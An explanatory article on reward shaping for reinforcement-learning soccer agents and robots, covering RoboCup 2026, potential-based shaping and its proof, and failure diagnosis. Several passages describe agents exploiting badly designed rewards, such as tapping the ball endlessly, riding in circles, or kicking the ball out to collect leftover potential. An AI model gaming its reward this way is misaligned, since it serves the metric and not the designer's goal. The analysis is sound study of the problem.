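# Reward Shaping in Simulated and Robotic Soccer

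## Robot soccer as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The designer usually knows which final outcomes deserve reward, such as scoring a goal or winning a match in soccer. These outcomes can be so rare that the program never reaches them by trial and error. The designer then adds smaller rewards along the way, such as a bonus for reaching the ball, a technique called reward shaping. Researchers have used it with soccer-playing programs and robots since the 1990s. Soccer is a suitable test because its aim is easy to state, but a player that moves at random almost never achieves it.

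### One attacker, one ball, one goal

A simple example is a lone attacker on half a pitch, with a ball and an undefended goal. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the positions and speeds of the attacker and the ball and, for a legged robot, the angle and speed of every joint. An *action* is something the attacker can do in one time step, such as turning by some angle or kicking with some power. The *policy* is the rule by which the attacker picks an action from what it observes. After each action, the attacker receives a *reward*, a single number that here is 1 if the ball has just crossed the goal line and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run, from the starting positions until the ball enters the goal or goes out of play, or time runs out. These terms are from the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

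Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a goal on the next step adds 1 to the return, and a goal 200 steps after that adds 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. An attacker that scores sooner therefore gets a higher return, even without an explicit penalty for delay.

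B-Human, a joint team of the University of Bremen and DFKI, Germany's national research centre for artificial intelligence, lists the inputs and outputs of its kicking policy for a real robot in *RL Walking and Kicking*. The robot cannot observe the full state, so the policy uses measurements and estimates: the tilt and rotation of the torso, the positions and velocities of the joints, the estimated position and velocity of the ball, and the policy's own last output. It also receives the desired kick direction and ball speed. The output is a target position for each of 12 or 13 joints, depending on the robot, and a small correction to the walking rhythm. The policy runs 50 times a second, so the 200 time steps above last four seconds.

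At that rate a ten-minute half contains 30,000 steps, and a side that scores five goals receives a reward on only five of them. This is a *sparse reward*, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. A humanoid with an untrained policy falls over long before it scores, so every episode returns zero and the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking one episode's actions above another's. Even a successful kick provides little information. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) describes its useful signal as an impulse of under 10 milliseconds, with delayed feedback about where the ball went. If a policy acts every 20 milliseconds, the whole contact can happen between two actions.

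A *shaping reward* is an extra reward that the designer adds to the *task reward*, the reward for what the designer actually wants, to guide learning. Sutton and Barto's slides for their textbook advise that a goal should specify what to achieve and not how to achieve it. Shaping partly departs from that advice, since a bonus for reaching the ball assumes something about how to score. The method works to the extent that such assumptions are right, which they often are, and the gain is then large. In Google Research Football, a video-game version of the sport, the task reward is +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded, and an optional shaping reward gives partial credit for bringing the ball closer to the opponents' goal. Kurach and colleagues (2019), who built the game, found that their agents beat its hard opponent only with the partial credit.

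### Where the experiments take place

RoboCup, the oldest of the test beds, is an annual competition that scientists founded in 1997 with the aim of building a team of humanoid robots that could beat the human world champions by 2050. It has simulation leagues, in which programs play one another on a simulated pitch, and leagues for physical robots. The first humanoid contest, held in Fukuoka in 2002, consisted of limited challenges rather than matches, according to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026).

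A whole match is a lot to learn at once, so researchers also study smaller problems taken from the simulated game. In keepaway, one group of players tries to keep the ball from another. Half Field Offense extends keepaway by adding a goal to attack. According to UT Austin Villa's *Half Field Offense*, the project page of the University of Texas team, an episode ends when the attackers score, the ball goes out, a defender or the goalkeeper wins it, or time runs out. Players see only what lies within a cone in front of them, unless the experimenter switches on a complete view. The experimenter also chooses how coarse the actions are. They range from Dash, Turn and Kick, which require the policy to choose a power or an angle, to Move, Dribble, Shoot and Pass, which follow a ready-made strategy. This choice affects how sparse the reward is in practice, because a policy that picks ready-made actions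 at random will sometimes score, while one that picks random powers and angles may never score.

Google Research Football offers the full game, with built-in players in the positions the learner does not control. DeepMind's simulated football does not provide ready-made movements. In its humanoid version, each player has a jointed body in a physics simulator, and the policy has to produce running and kicking as well as teamwork. DeepMind later moved to physical humanoid robots about half a metre tall.

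The humanoids that now dominate competition are larger. HTWK Leipzig describes the Booster K1, made by the Beijing company Booster Robotics, as about one metre tall and weighing 20 kilograms. The company's larger T1 entered RoboCup through the Adult Size class.

### RoboCup 2026

At Incheon, South Korea, in July 2026, RoboCup held its humanoid competition as a single Humanoid Soccer League, with Small, Middle and Large divisions. The new league merged one that had required every team to use the same robot, in recent years the small NAO, with another that had let teams build their own. The league's *Results 2026* lists the winners as Invic of Wuhan University (Small), B-Human (Middle) and Tsinghua Hephaestus (Large). The merger did not bring back a variety of robot bodies. Thirty-eight teams used Booster robots, up from five the year before, as Liu and Wei (2026) reported for Xinhua in *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军*.

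On 5 July B-Human beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0 in the first match between two teams of eleven humanoids. The RoboCup Federation announced it as a full 11-against-11 game, but DFKI's *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (2026) reports that it was an exhibition of one half on an enlarged field. Most humanoid matches that year had three robots a side, and some had five. According to its *Change Log 2026*, B-Human wrote a separate strategy for the larger game and a faster method of assigning players to positions, because the old method was too slow to place ten field players in real time. The match is good evidence about the robots' robustness but weak evidence about learned teamwork, because people programmed the teamwork.

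The Middle Division comes closer to a controlled comparison. All sixteen teams had the same robot, and all used movements trained by reinforcement learning. Many used the manufacturer's movements as supplied, whereas B-Human trained its own and won its eight matches by a combined 73 goals to 3. DFKI credits these movements with a decisive advantage. It may well be right, but it is one of the two institutions behind the team, and B-Human also had positioning and passing code that it had refined over many seasons. Settling the matter would take an *ablation*, in which the same team plays again with one component removed. DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that B-Human again won by wide margins in Beijing in August, beating HTWK Robots 9–0 and 13–3 in two more finals on fields of 22 by 14 metres.

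### What the leading teams learn and what they program

The best teams gave surprisingly similar answers in *Software Survey 2026*, a form that teams filled in before the tournament. Tsinghua Hephaestus uses reinforcement learning for walking, kicking and standing up. B-Human already had learned walking and kicking and planned to add getting up, which its change log confirms it did. HTWK Robots, runner-up in the Middle Division, had trained walking and kicking but still relied on the manufacturer for getting up and for a ready-made walk. Some teams still use older methods. Hamburg Bit-Bots, second in the Small Division, bases its walk on an engine from the French team Rhoban, and CAU Mountain&Sea (2026), second in the Large, combines reinforcement learning with control based on a model of the body.

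Tsinghua's robots choose what to do using behaviour trees, which are branching sets of conditions and actions that the team writes out in files. HTWK's robots go through a list of small programs until one applies to the situation. B-Human's software has three layers. The lowest carries out skills such as going to the ball and kicking it, the middle one controls the individual robot, and the top one assigns roles according to a tactic. A conventional path planner steers the robot around obstacles.

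B-Human's positioning code is also a kind of reward design. *Position Role* explains that a programmer writes a function that rates every spot on the pitch, typically by multiplying several scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as closeness to the tactical base position and distance from the ball. The robot then uses numerical hill climbing to move towards the best-rated spot. When the goalkeeper repeatedly stayed in its goal although the software had found a better position further up the pitch, the team changed one term of the rating from a circle to an ellipse. For dribbling and duels, B-Human sums attracting and repelling fields around the goal, the touchline and other robots. These "potential fields" steer the robot directly during play and are unrelated to the potentials in reward shaping, which act only during training.

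One exception is whIRLwind Amsterdam, which finished fourth in the Middle Division. The *whIRLwind RoboCup 2026 qualification document* (Honkoop) lists goalkeeping and behaviours among the team's uses of reinforcement learning, but it was written before the team's Booster robots arrived, so it is weak evidence of what ran in Incheon. Tsinghua would also like to use reinforcement learning for such tasks. The *Tsinghua Hephaestus 2026 Team Description Paper* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), written after the team won the Adult Size title in 2025, names a narrow range of skills and weak collaboration between robots as the team's main limitations.

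In matches between physical robots, reward functions mostly shape how the robots move. *Team Description for RoboCup 2026* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes how B-Human trains its kick in simulation. The robot must walk to and around the ball from any distance and send it in a given direction at a given speed. The trained robot walks at up to 1.5 metres per second while playing the ball and kicks it at up to 10 metres per second. Hand-written layers decide whether to shoot or pass. This division avoids much of the sparse-reward problem, because a kick succeeds or fails within seconds. Learning from goals and learning to play as a team have so far happened mainly in simulation.

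### Four failures and a test

When a trained player plays badly, four different things may have gone wrong, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

In a *changed optimum*, the best policy under the shaped reward is not the best policy for the task. The standard example is a robot that earns a bonus for touching the ball and keeps touching it instead of scoring. In a *search failure*, training does not find a policy that would earn more of the same reward, as happened with the Google Research Football agents that were rewarded only for goals. An *incomplete objective* is a task reward that leaves out something the designer wanted. Some of the policies that Kurach and colleagues trained used the switch-player action to hand play over to the built-in AI, which a reward that counts goals does not discourage. In a *simulator error*, a policy relies on physics or sensing that the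 real world does not share. Röfer and colleagues had to work around incorrect floor friction in their simulator and faulty collision checks between the ball and the soles of the feet. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025), walking and kicking learned in simulation failed on the physical robot.

Watching a player is often not enough to tell why it behaves as it does. A humanoid that rolls to the ball may already be earning the maximum reward, or it may never have discovered walking.

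Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher at Stanford, devised a test for this situation while working on autonomous helicopters, and described it in the lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. If the learned controller flies well in simulation but not in reality, the problem is the simulator. If it flies badly even in simulation, a human pilot flies too, and both flights are scored with the reward used in training. If the pilot's flight scores higher, the learning algorithm has failed to maximize the reward. If the pilot flies better but scores no higher, the problem is the reward. Ng calls this comparison the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018).

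Comparing a learned soccer player's return with that of a competent hand-written player can help show whether the reward or the search is at fault. Suppose that a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, each step spent near the ball earns 0.01, an episode lasts at most 300 steps, and γ is 1 for simplicity. The hand-written attacker spends 40 steps near the ball and scores, for a return of 1.40. The learned attacker stands beside the ball for 260 steps and never shoots, for a return of 2.60. The reward is at fault because scoring ends the episode and stops the bonuses. If the bonus is cut to 0.001, the hand-written attacker earns 1.04 and the learned one 0.26. If training still produces the same idle player, the search has failed, even though the behaviour on the pitch is identical to that in the first case.

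Ng's test can show that the reward is at fault, but not whether the shaping changed the optimal policy or the task reward was incomplete. Comparing the two players on the task reward alone distinguishes these cases. If the hand-written player scores more goals but has the lower shaped return, the shaping is at fault. If the learned player does at least as well on goals and the designer still objects to how it plays, the designer wanted something besides goals.

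If a hand-written player earns a higher return than the learned one, this proves that the search failed to find a better policy, though the reward may be faulty too. If it earns a lower return, this shows only that the reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and a third policy may be the best under that reward. With the bonus at 0.01, an attacker could loiter for 260 steps, score on the last of them and collect 3.60, more than either player in the example. Loitering is a poor way to play against a defender or with γ below 1, so the bonus has changed which policy is optimal, and the idle player's policy is not optimal even under the changed reward.

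All of this assumes a hand-written player that is better than the learned one, but hand-written play also has faults. Irving (2026) reports in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* that the free-kick code of the team, which finished fourth in the Large Division at Incheon, repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate when there was none on the field. Good hand-written play is still easy to find for decisions and positioning, but it is becoming scarce for walking and kicking because teams such as B-Human have replaced their hand-written movements with learned ones.

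## Bonuses for touching the ball and rewards based on potentials

People wrote the decision-making code for nearly every team at the first two RoboCup competitions, in 1997 and 1998, but two American entries left much of that work to genetic programming. This method starts from a population of mostly random programs, scores each one, and breeds the next generation from the best by swapping and altering pieces of their code. Unlike reinforcement learning, it gives a team of programs one score after a match, called its *fitness*, instead of a reward at every step, and it does not estimate how good a situation is. The designers still faced the problem of sparse rewards, because the score had to separate very weak teams from slightly better ones before any of them could play competently.

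### Two evolved teams

The players of Darwin United, the 1998 team, had only the simulator's basic commands of turning, dashing and kicking. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describe a fitness function that gave credit for good play without goals. Fitness was a penalty, so lower was better. The Andre and Teller preprint gives the terms in more detail:

| Term | How a player improved its score | Size |
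|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the ball | Moved, then saw the ball from closer than at the start | Up to 0.001 |
| Kicking | Kicked the ball and saw it roll out of kicking range; ignoring a ball within reach cost points | Up to 0.01 |
| Side of the pitch | The ball spent more time near the opponents' goal | Up to 0.1 |
| Being "alive" | Turned once and ran forward once | 1 |
| Goals | The team scored | 1 per goal, at most 10 |
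| Result | The team won or drew | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss |

The three smallest terms together could change the fitness by about 0.11, while one goal changed it by 1, so a team could not make up for a missing goal by running to the ball and kicking it. Andre and Teller note that the smaller terms had no appreciable effect once a team scored regularly. The ordering was not quite strict among the largest terms, since a team that lost while scoring ten goals had the same 30 points as one that drew 0–0.

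Teams also had to qualify to play harder opponents. They began on an empty field, where they had to score within 30 seconds, and then met players that stood still and kicked any ball that came near. Teams that scored against these players faced the 1997 champions, from Humboldt University in Berlin, and teams that scored against the champions played one another. Andre and Teller spent about two hours writing simple routines for running to the ball and kicking it. They gave these routines to the first generation, and evolution could then rewrite them.

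Darwin United won one match, lost one and drew one at RoboCup 1998, finishing below seventeen other teams. It drew with the winner of its group by using an offside trap that had evolved in matches against the 1997 champions. Three matches are weak evidence of a team's strength. Andre and Teller also did not report evolving a team without the partial credit, so their results do not show how much that credit helped.

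In *Genetic Programming Produced Competitive Soccer Softbot Teams for RoboCup97*, Luke reports that the University of Maryland group's 1997 fitness function at first combined goals with time in possession, average ball position, successful passes and other factors. Whole populations then settled on poor strategies. In the most persistent one, which Luke calls "kiddie-soccer", every player chased the ball and tried to kick it into the goal. The group switched to goal difference alone, and the population eventually found better strategies. Some players began to hang back near their own goal, and later teams spread out over the field and passed. The submitted team won its first two matches against hand-written opponents.

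Luke's account does not clearly show that kiddie-soccer came from players exploiting a badly chosen bonus. Chasing the ball did earn credit for possession, so the extra terms may have helped the strategy persist. But Luke attributes its dominance to the many goals it scored against early teams, which could not defend. Under goal difference, it was a search failure, since better strategies existed and the population took many generations to find them. Luke calls the observations "admittedly anecdotal". The final run took months, and the group could not repeat it.

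Goal difference could rank the Maryland teams from the start because Luke's programs had ready-made functions for intercepting the ball and kicking it towards the goal, and early matches had very high scores. In Darwin United's early generations, nearly every match would have ended without a goal, so goal difference could not have ranked the teams.

### The vibrating player and the circling bicycle

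The standard example of a shaping reward that changes the optimal policy is a robot that keeps touching the ball instead of scoring. It comes from a much-repeated story in which the player "vibrates" beside the ball. Parr (2024) tells this version in the lecture slides *Shaping* without giving a source. People usually trace the story to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which introduced potential-based shaping, and often name Andre and Teller as the researchers who saw it happen.

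The evidence for this is thin. Neither version of Andre and Teller's paper mentions a vibrating player, and their published fitness function is unlikely to have produced one. A kick improved a player's score only if the player then saw the ball roll out of kicking range, and all its kicks together added at most 0.01. Andre and Teller may have added that condition because an earlier version of the function led a player to tap the ball on the spot, but this is a guess. Parr's account also omits the size of the bonus and the learning method. The story illustrates a real mechanism, as a short calculation will show, but it is poor evidence of how often that mechanism operates in practice.

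Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) give a first-hand account of a similar case in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalize riding away from it. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. They add that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable for a bicycle, which probably made this behaviour easier to learn.

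The bicycle story has also changed in the retelling. In Parr's slides, the bicycle circles because the bonus for balancing outweighs the reward for arriving. A designer who believed that version would reduce the balancing bonus, but Randløv and Alstrøm's own account suggests penalizing the bicycle for riding away from the goal.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, reduces the problem to a bicycle moving along a row of four places that leads to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 to the reward for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, a bicycle that moves back and forth for long enough accumulates more reward than the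 goal provides.

### How large a bonus is too large

With discounting, the total from an endless loop is finite, and the designer can calculate when it exceeds the value of a goal. Take an attacker at the ball, with γ = 0.99. A goal pays 1 and ends the episode. If the goal is 100 steps away, it is now worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. Now add a bonus b for touching the ball, and suppose that the attacker can touch it every second step forever. The touches are worth

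b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b / (1 − γ²) ≈ 50b

Tapping the ball forever earns more than scoring when 50b exceeds 0.366, so the bonus b only has to be above roughly 0.007. Even with a bonus of 0.01 and a goal worth 1, the attacker that taps forever earns 0.50, while the one that scores earns 0.37.

This comparison assumes that the scorer collects no bonuses on the way to the goal. If it dribbles and touches the ball every second step, as the idle player does, the two earn the same amount until the goal. Scoring is then worth 1 and continuing to touch the ball is worth about 50b, so idling is better only if b is above 0.02. This limit falls as γ rises. With γ = 0.999, an endless series of touches is worth about 500b, and the limit is 0.002. Designers often raise γ in long games so that distant goals count for more, but this also allows a smaller touch bonus to make idling better than scoring.

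A smaller bonus can stop the idling and still change which policy is best. Suppose b is 0.001 and the attacker can either take a single long shot that enters the goal after 100 steps or dribble the ball in, which takes 105. Under the task reward alone, the shot's return is 0.366 and the dribble's is 0.348. With the bonus, the shot's return is 0.367 and the dribble's, with 53 touches, is 0.381. A player trained on this reward would still score, but more slowly than it should, and a designer watching it might never suspect that the bonus is the cause.

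### Paying for a position instead of an event

Ng and colleagues' remedy is to give every state a number, its *potential* Φ, and to reward changes in that number. When the player moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards a player for moving to a better state and penalizes it for moving back. The touch bonus becomes a potential if Φ is 0.01 while the player is in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise. A player that steps up to the ball then receives 0.99 × 0.01 − 0 = 0.0099. When it steps away again, it receives 0.99 × 0 − 0.01 = −0.01. This penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.0099 in the return. The loop therefore adds exactly zero to the return, however many times the player repeats it.

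The same cancellation occurs along any path. Each step adds γ times the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts that same potential. Over an endless episode, with potentials that stay within fixed limits, only the starting potential remains:

F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ + … = −Φ(starting state)

A player that starts in contact with the ball therefore loses 0.01 from its return however it plays. Since the player cannot choose where it starts, the shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. This holds whatever the player can see, so in simulation a designer can compute Φ from the ball's exact position even if the policy receives only a noisy estimate of it.

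Parr explains the idea behind this for the case without discounting, where the shaping rewards around any closed loop must add up to zero. Height on a hillside has the same property, because a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended. Klassen fixes the bicycle example this way by giving the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, so a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. A round trip then has a total reward of −2, the same as without any bonus.

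### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to a *Markov decision process*, a formal description of a task by its states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards and discount factor. Adding the potential-based shaping reward F defined above to the reward R of any such task does not change which policies are optimal.

The proof, which Klassen sets out in full, uses the *Q-value*. Q(s, a) is the return that a player can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays optimally afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

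Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the average add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The middle terms, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), are the shaping reward F. Now write Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s):

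Q′(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q′ must give the Q-values of the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action with the highest value stays the same.

The identity also holds for policies that are not optimal, which matters because training rarely finds an optimal one. If a player's expected return is within 0.02 of the best possible under the shaped reward, it is also within 0.02 of the best under the task reward. If a learned player and a hand-written one begin from the same start, the one with the higher expected shaped return also has the higher expected task return. With a potential-based reward, the designer can therefore rule out a changed optimum and look for another fault.

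### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. In Klassen's slides, the ideal potential Φ(s) is the return that an optimal player can expect from s. The best achievable value in the shaped task is then zero in every state. Because the shaped reward is zero on average for an optimal action and immediately negative on average for a worse one, the learner no longer has to connect an action with a goal hundreds of steps later. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate can also help.

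Klassen describes two such estimates from the experiments by Ng and colleagues. One is for a player crossing a square grid from one corner to the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Since the player makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, the estimate is minus the number of squares left to cross, divided by 0.8. A player ten squares away has a potential of −12.5. The experiments used both this potential and half of it, to test the effect of a badly scaled estimate.

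In the second experiment the player had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

where n is the number of subgoals achieved and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps needed. It rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after the fourth flag. This form suits a task with known stages, and an attack in soccer could have stages such as reaching the ball, controlling it and getting within shooting range. If the player loses the ball, n goes down and the player repays what it received for winning it. A plain bonus for each stage would pay again every time the player lost the ball and won it back.

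### In what sense potentials are necessary

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is harmless, and so is adding a difference of potentials. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the task. In Parr's version, every shaping reward that does not come from a potential changes the optimal policy of at least one task.

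Other bonuses can therefore be safe in a particular task. In a penalty kick, the taker may touch the ball only once, so a bonus for touching it adds the same amount to every attempt that could score and doesn't change which penalty is best. In open play, the same bonus makes the tapping loop possible. A designer who relies on such a bonus has to know which loops the game allows, which is hard in a physics simulator because players find movements that nobody expected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theory to individual tasks and characterizes the full set of reward changes that leave a given task's optimal policies unchanged.

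### Endings, discounting and slow learning

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong in a program. One is that the potential must be zero in a *terminal state*, a state that ends the episode. Suppose that Φ rises with the ball's position from 0 at the attackers' own goal line to 0.5 at the opponents', and that the program keeps this value when play stops. A goal earns a reward of 1, losing the ball ends the episode, and discounting is negligible. An attack that scores one time in ten, and otherwise loses the ball at a spot with potential 0.3, is worth 0.1 on the task reward. Kicking the ball out of play beside the opponents' goal is worth nothing. Adding the leftover potentials makes the attack worth 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.42 and kicking the ball out worth 0.5, so the player learns to kick it out.

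Setting the final potential to zero removes this incentive, though it can seem to penalize goals. An attacker that scores from a state with potential 0.5 receives only 0.5 on the last step. Kicking the ball out from the same state yields −0.5, so scoring is still better by exactly 1. The condition is easy to overlook because a discounted game can be treated mathematically as continuing forever in a final state where nothing happens. Each further step there adds γΦ − Φ, and the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ. A training program stops when the episode ends, so it never adds them.

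Another common mistake is to leave out γ and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the shaping must use the same discount factor as the learner, and Parr notes that people sometimes omit it. Omitting γ adds a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step, so the player receives a small reward for staying in a good position.

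An attacker in a state with potential 0.4 might choose between shooting now, with a 60 per cent chance of scoring, and waiting 20 steps for a 70 per cent chance. A miss ends the episode, and the potential stays at 0.4 until the shot. With γ = 0.99, the task reward favours shooting now, by 0.60 to 0.57. If the shaping leaves out γ, waiting becomes the better choice, worth 0.99²⁰ × (0.7 − 0.4), or 0.25, against 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 for shooting now. Restoring γ lowers the value of waiting to 0.17, so shooting now is better again. Leaving out γ is a much milder error than a flat bonus, since endless tapping would earn about half the touch bonus in total rather than fifty times it. Designers may accept the error knowingly, and researchers later trained attackers in Half Field Offense with rewards for changes in distance that left out γ.

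Parr warns that a bad potential delays convergence and wastes exploration, although the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. Even a sensible potential can mislead a learner early on. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the ball in metres and γ is 0.99. A humanoid standing still ten metres from the ball receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step. If falling over ends the episode, it receives 10 at once. Over an endless episode, the standing robot's discounted shaping rewards also total 10, so shaping favours neither choice. But a learner that has experienced only short stretches of play may come to prefer falling, a search failure that the theorem does not rule out.

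The proof also assumes a single learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. When several players learn at once, the guarantee concerns equilibria, which are sets of policies where no player gains by changing only its own policy.

### Shaping as a first guess

If shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it can help only by changing how the learner reaches that policy. Some learners store a Q-value for each state and action, starting with initial values, often all zero, and correcting them with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that for these learners, shaping with a potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the initial values.

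*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the result with two learners. One receives the shaping reward and starts from some set of Q-values. The other receives only the task reward r, but its initial value for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). Both go through the same sequence of experiences. In Q-learning, a standard method, the shaped learner corrects its value after each step in proportion to

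r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other learner's values are Q + Φ, so its correction is in proportion to

r + γ max ( Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ) − ( Q(s, a) + Φ(s) )

The two expressions are equal, so both learners make the same correction after the first step. Their values still differ by exactly Φ(s) after that step and every later one. The learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, because adding 0.3 to the value of every action in a state does not change which is highest, or by how much. This condition holds if they always choose the highest-valued action, or if they choose it most of the time and a random one otherwise.

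For this kind of learner, a potential is a first guess at how good each state is, which the learner gradually corrects through experience. The designer could provide the same information by setting the initial values, and Wiewiora suggested doing so because it is simpler.

The equivalence also explains why a good potential may help little. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the benefit depends on the initial Q-values and on the size of the task reward. Even with the ideal potential, under which the best action in every state has a value of zero and all others are negative, learning is slow if the initial values are too low or too high. If they are all −5 and the first action the learner tries turns out to be worth −0.1, that action looks far better than the untried ones, and a learner that mostly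 picks the best-rated action will keep repeating it. If the initial values are all +5, every untried action looks better than any the learner knows, so it has to try them all repeatedly before the estimates come down.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) notes that the equivalence holds only under unrealistically strict conditions, such as both learners seeing the same samples. It also cites later work on learners that usually take the best-rated action and sometimes a random one. Potential-based shaping does not directly affect how fast these learners learn, which depends instead on how optimistic the initial values are compared with the potential. Some forms of shaping provably speed up learning for learners that build a model of their environment.

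Wiewiora's advice is hard to follow with a neural network, the usual form of a policy or value estimate in recent robot soccer. A designer can fill in a table of Q-values for every state and action, but a network computes its values from thousands or millions of shared weights, and no simple setting of those weights yields a chosen potential. The designer could add Φ to the network's output or pretrain the network to reproduce it, but adding F to the reward is often less work. The equivalence also does not apply directly to a policy like B-Human's kick, which outputs target joint positions instead of comparing stored values for a list of actions. The theorem about optimal policies still holds there, because it concerns the task and not the learning method.

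*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, reports that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct bonuses, without the guarantee that potentials provide. It adds that studies finding faster learning with potentials have mostly used grid worlds or other small systems. Parr tells students that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, but the study's account is more convincing for robots. There is a good reason to use direct bonuses there, because someone who adds a penalty for jerky movement or a leaning torso usually wants the finished policy to move differently. A potential cannot achieve that, since it leaves the order of policies unchanged. Such a penalty repairs an incomplete objective, so it belongs in the task reward.

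## Rewards for approaching, dribbling and shooting in simulated matches

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, Hausknecht and Stone (2015) trained a lone attacker to score in an empty goal, using a nearly potential-based reward. They used Half Field Offense with basic actions such as dashing and kicking instead of ready-made ones. Each episode began with the attacker and the ball at random positions in the attacking half and lasted at most 500 steps. The attacker received 58 numbers as input, mostly angles and distances to objects on the pitch.

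A reward for goals alone did not work. Hausknecht (2016), in *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that an attacker trained that way never learned even to approach the ball. Hausknecht and Stone called it "disappointing" that they had to engineer a reward, and wrote this one:

r = (decrease in distance from attacker to ball) + K + 3 × (decrease in distance from ball to goal) + 5G

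K is 1 the first time in an episode that the attacker gets close enough to kick, and 0 at every other step. G is 1 when the attacker scores. Because K is 1 only once per episode, the attacker gains no extra reward by tapping the ball repeatedly. It also gains nothing by running in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did, because moving away from the ball subtracts as much reward as moving towards it adds.

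### Why the ball's progress counts three times

Suppose the attacker stands at the ball and kicks it 10 metres straight towards the goal. The ball is now 10 metres closer to the goal but 10 metres further from the attacker. With equal weights, the two terms would cancel, and the attacker would earn nothing until it ran after the ball. With a weight of 3 on the ball's distance to the goal, the kick immediately earns 30 − 10 = 20.

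A kick can earn an immediate positive reward even when it is well off target. If the goal is far away, a 10-metre kick at an angle to it brings the ball closer by 10 metres times the cosine of that angle. The immediate reward is positive as long as the cosine is above one third, which allows an error of about 70 degrees to either side. With equal weights, no kick would earn an immediate positive reward. An untrained attacker kicks in random directions, so this wide margin helps it learn that kicking is worthwhile.

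Taken together, the distance terms are the change in a potential:

Φ = −(distance from attacker to ball) − 3 × (distance from ball to goal)

The reward adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential-based shaping only if γ is 1. When γ is below 1, it differs from potential-based shaping by (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is a small penalty for distance at each step because Φ is never positive. With γ = 0.99 and the attacker at the ball 20 metres from goal, Φ is −60 and the penalty is 0.6 per step. This penalty encourages the attacker to move the ball forward sooner than the task reward alone would.

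### Seven attackers and a champion

Each attacker trained for about 20,000 episodes, which took three days on one graphics card. The attackers began to earn small rewards for approaching the ball after about 1,500 episodes. They learned to kick it towards the goal between episodes 2,000 and 8,000, and started scoring around episode 10,000. These stages followed the order of the terms in the reward.

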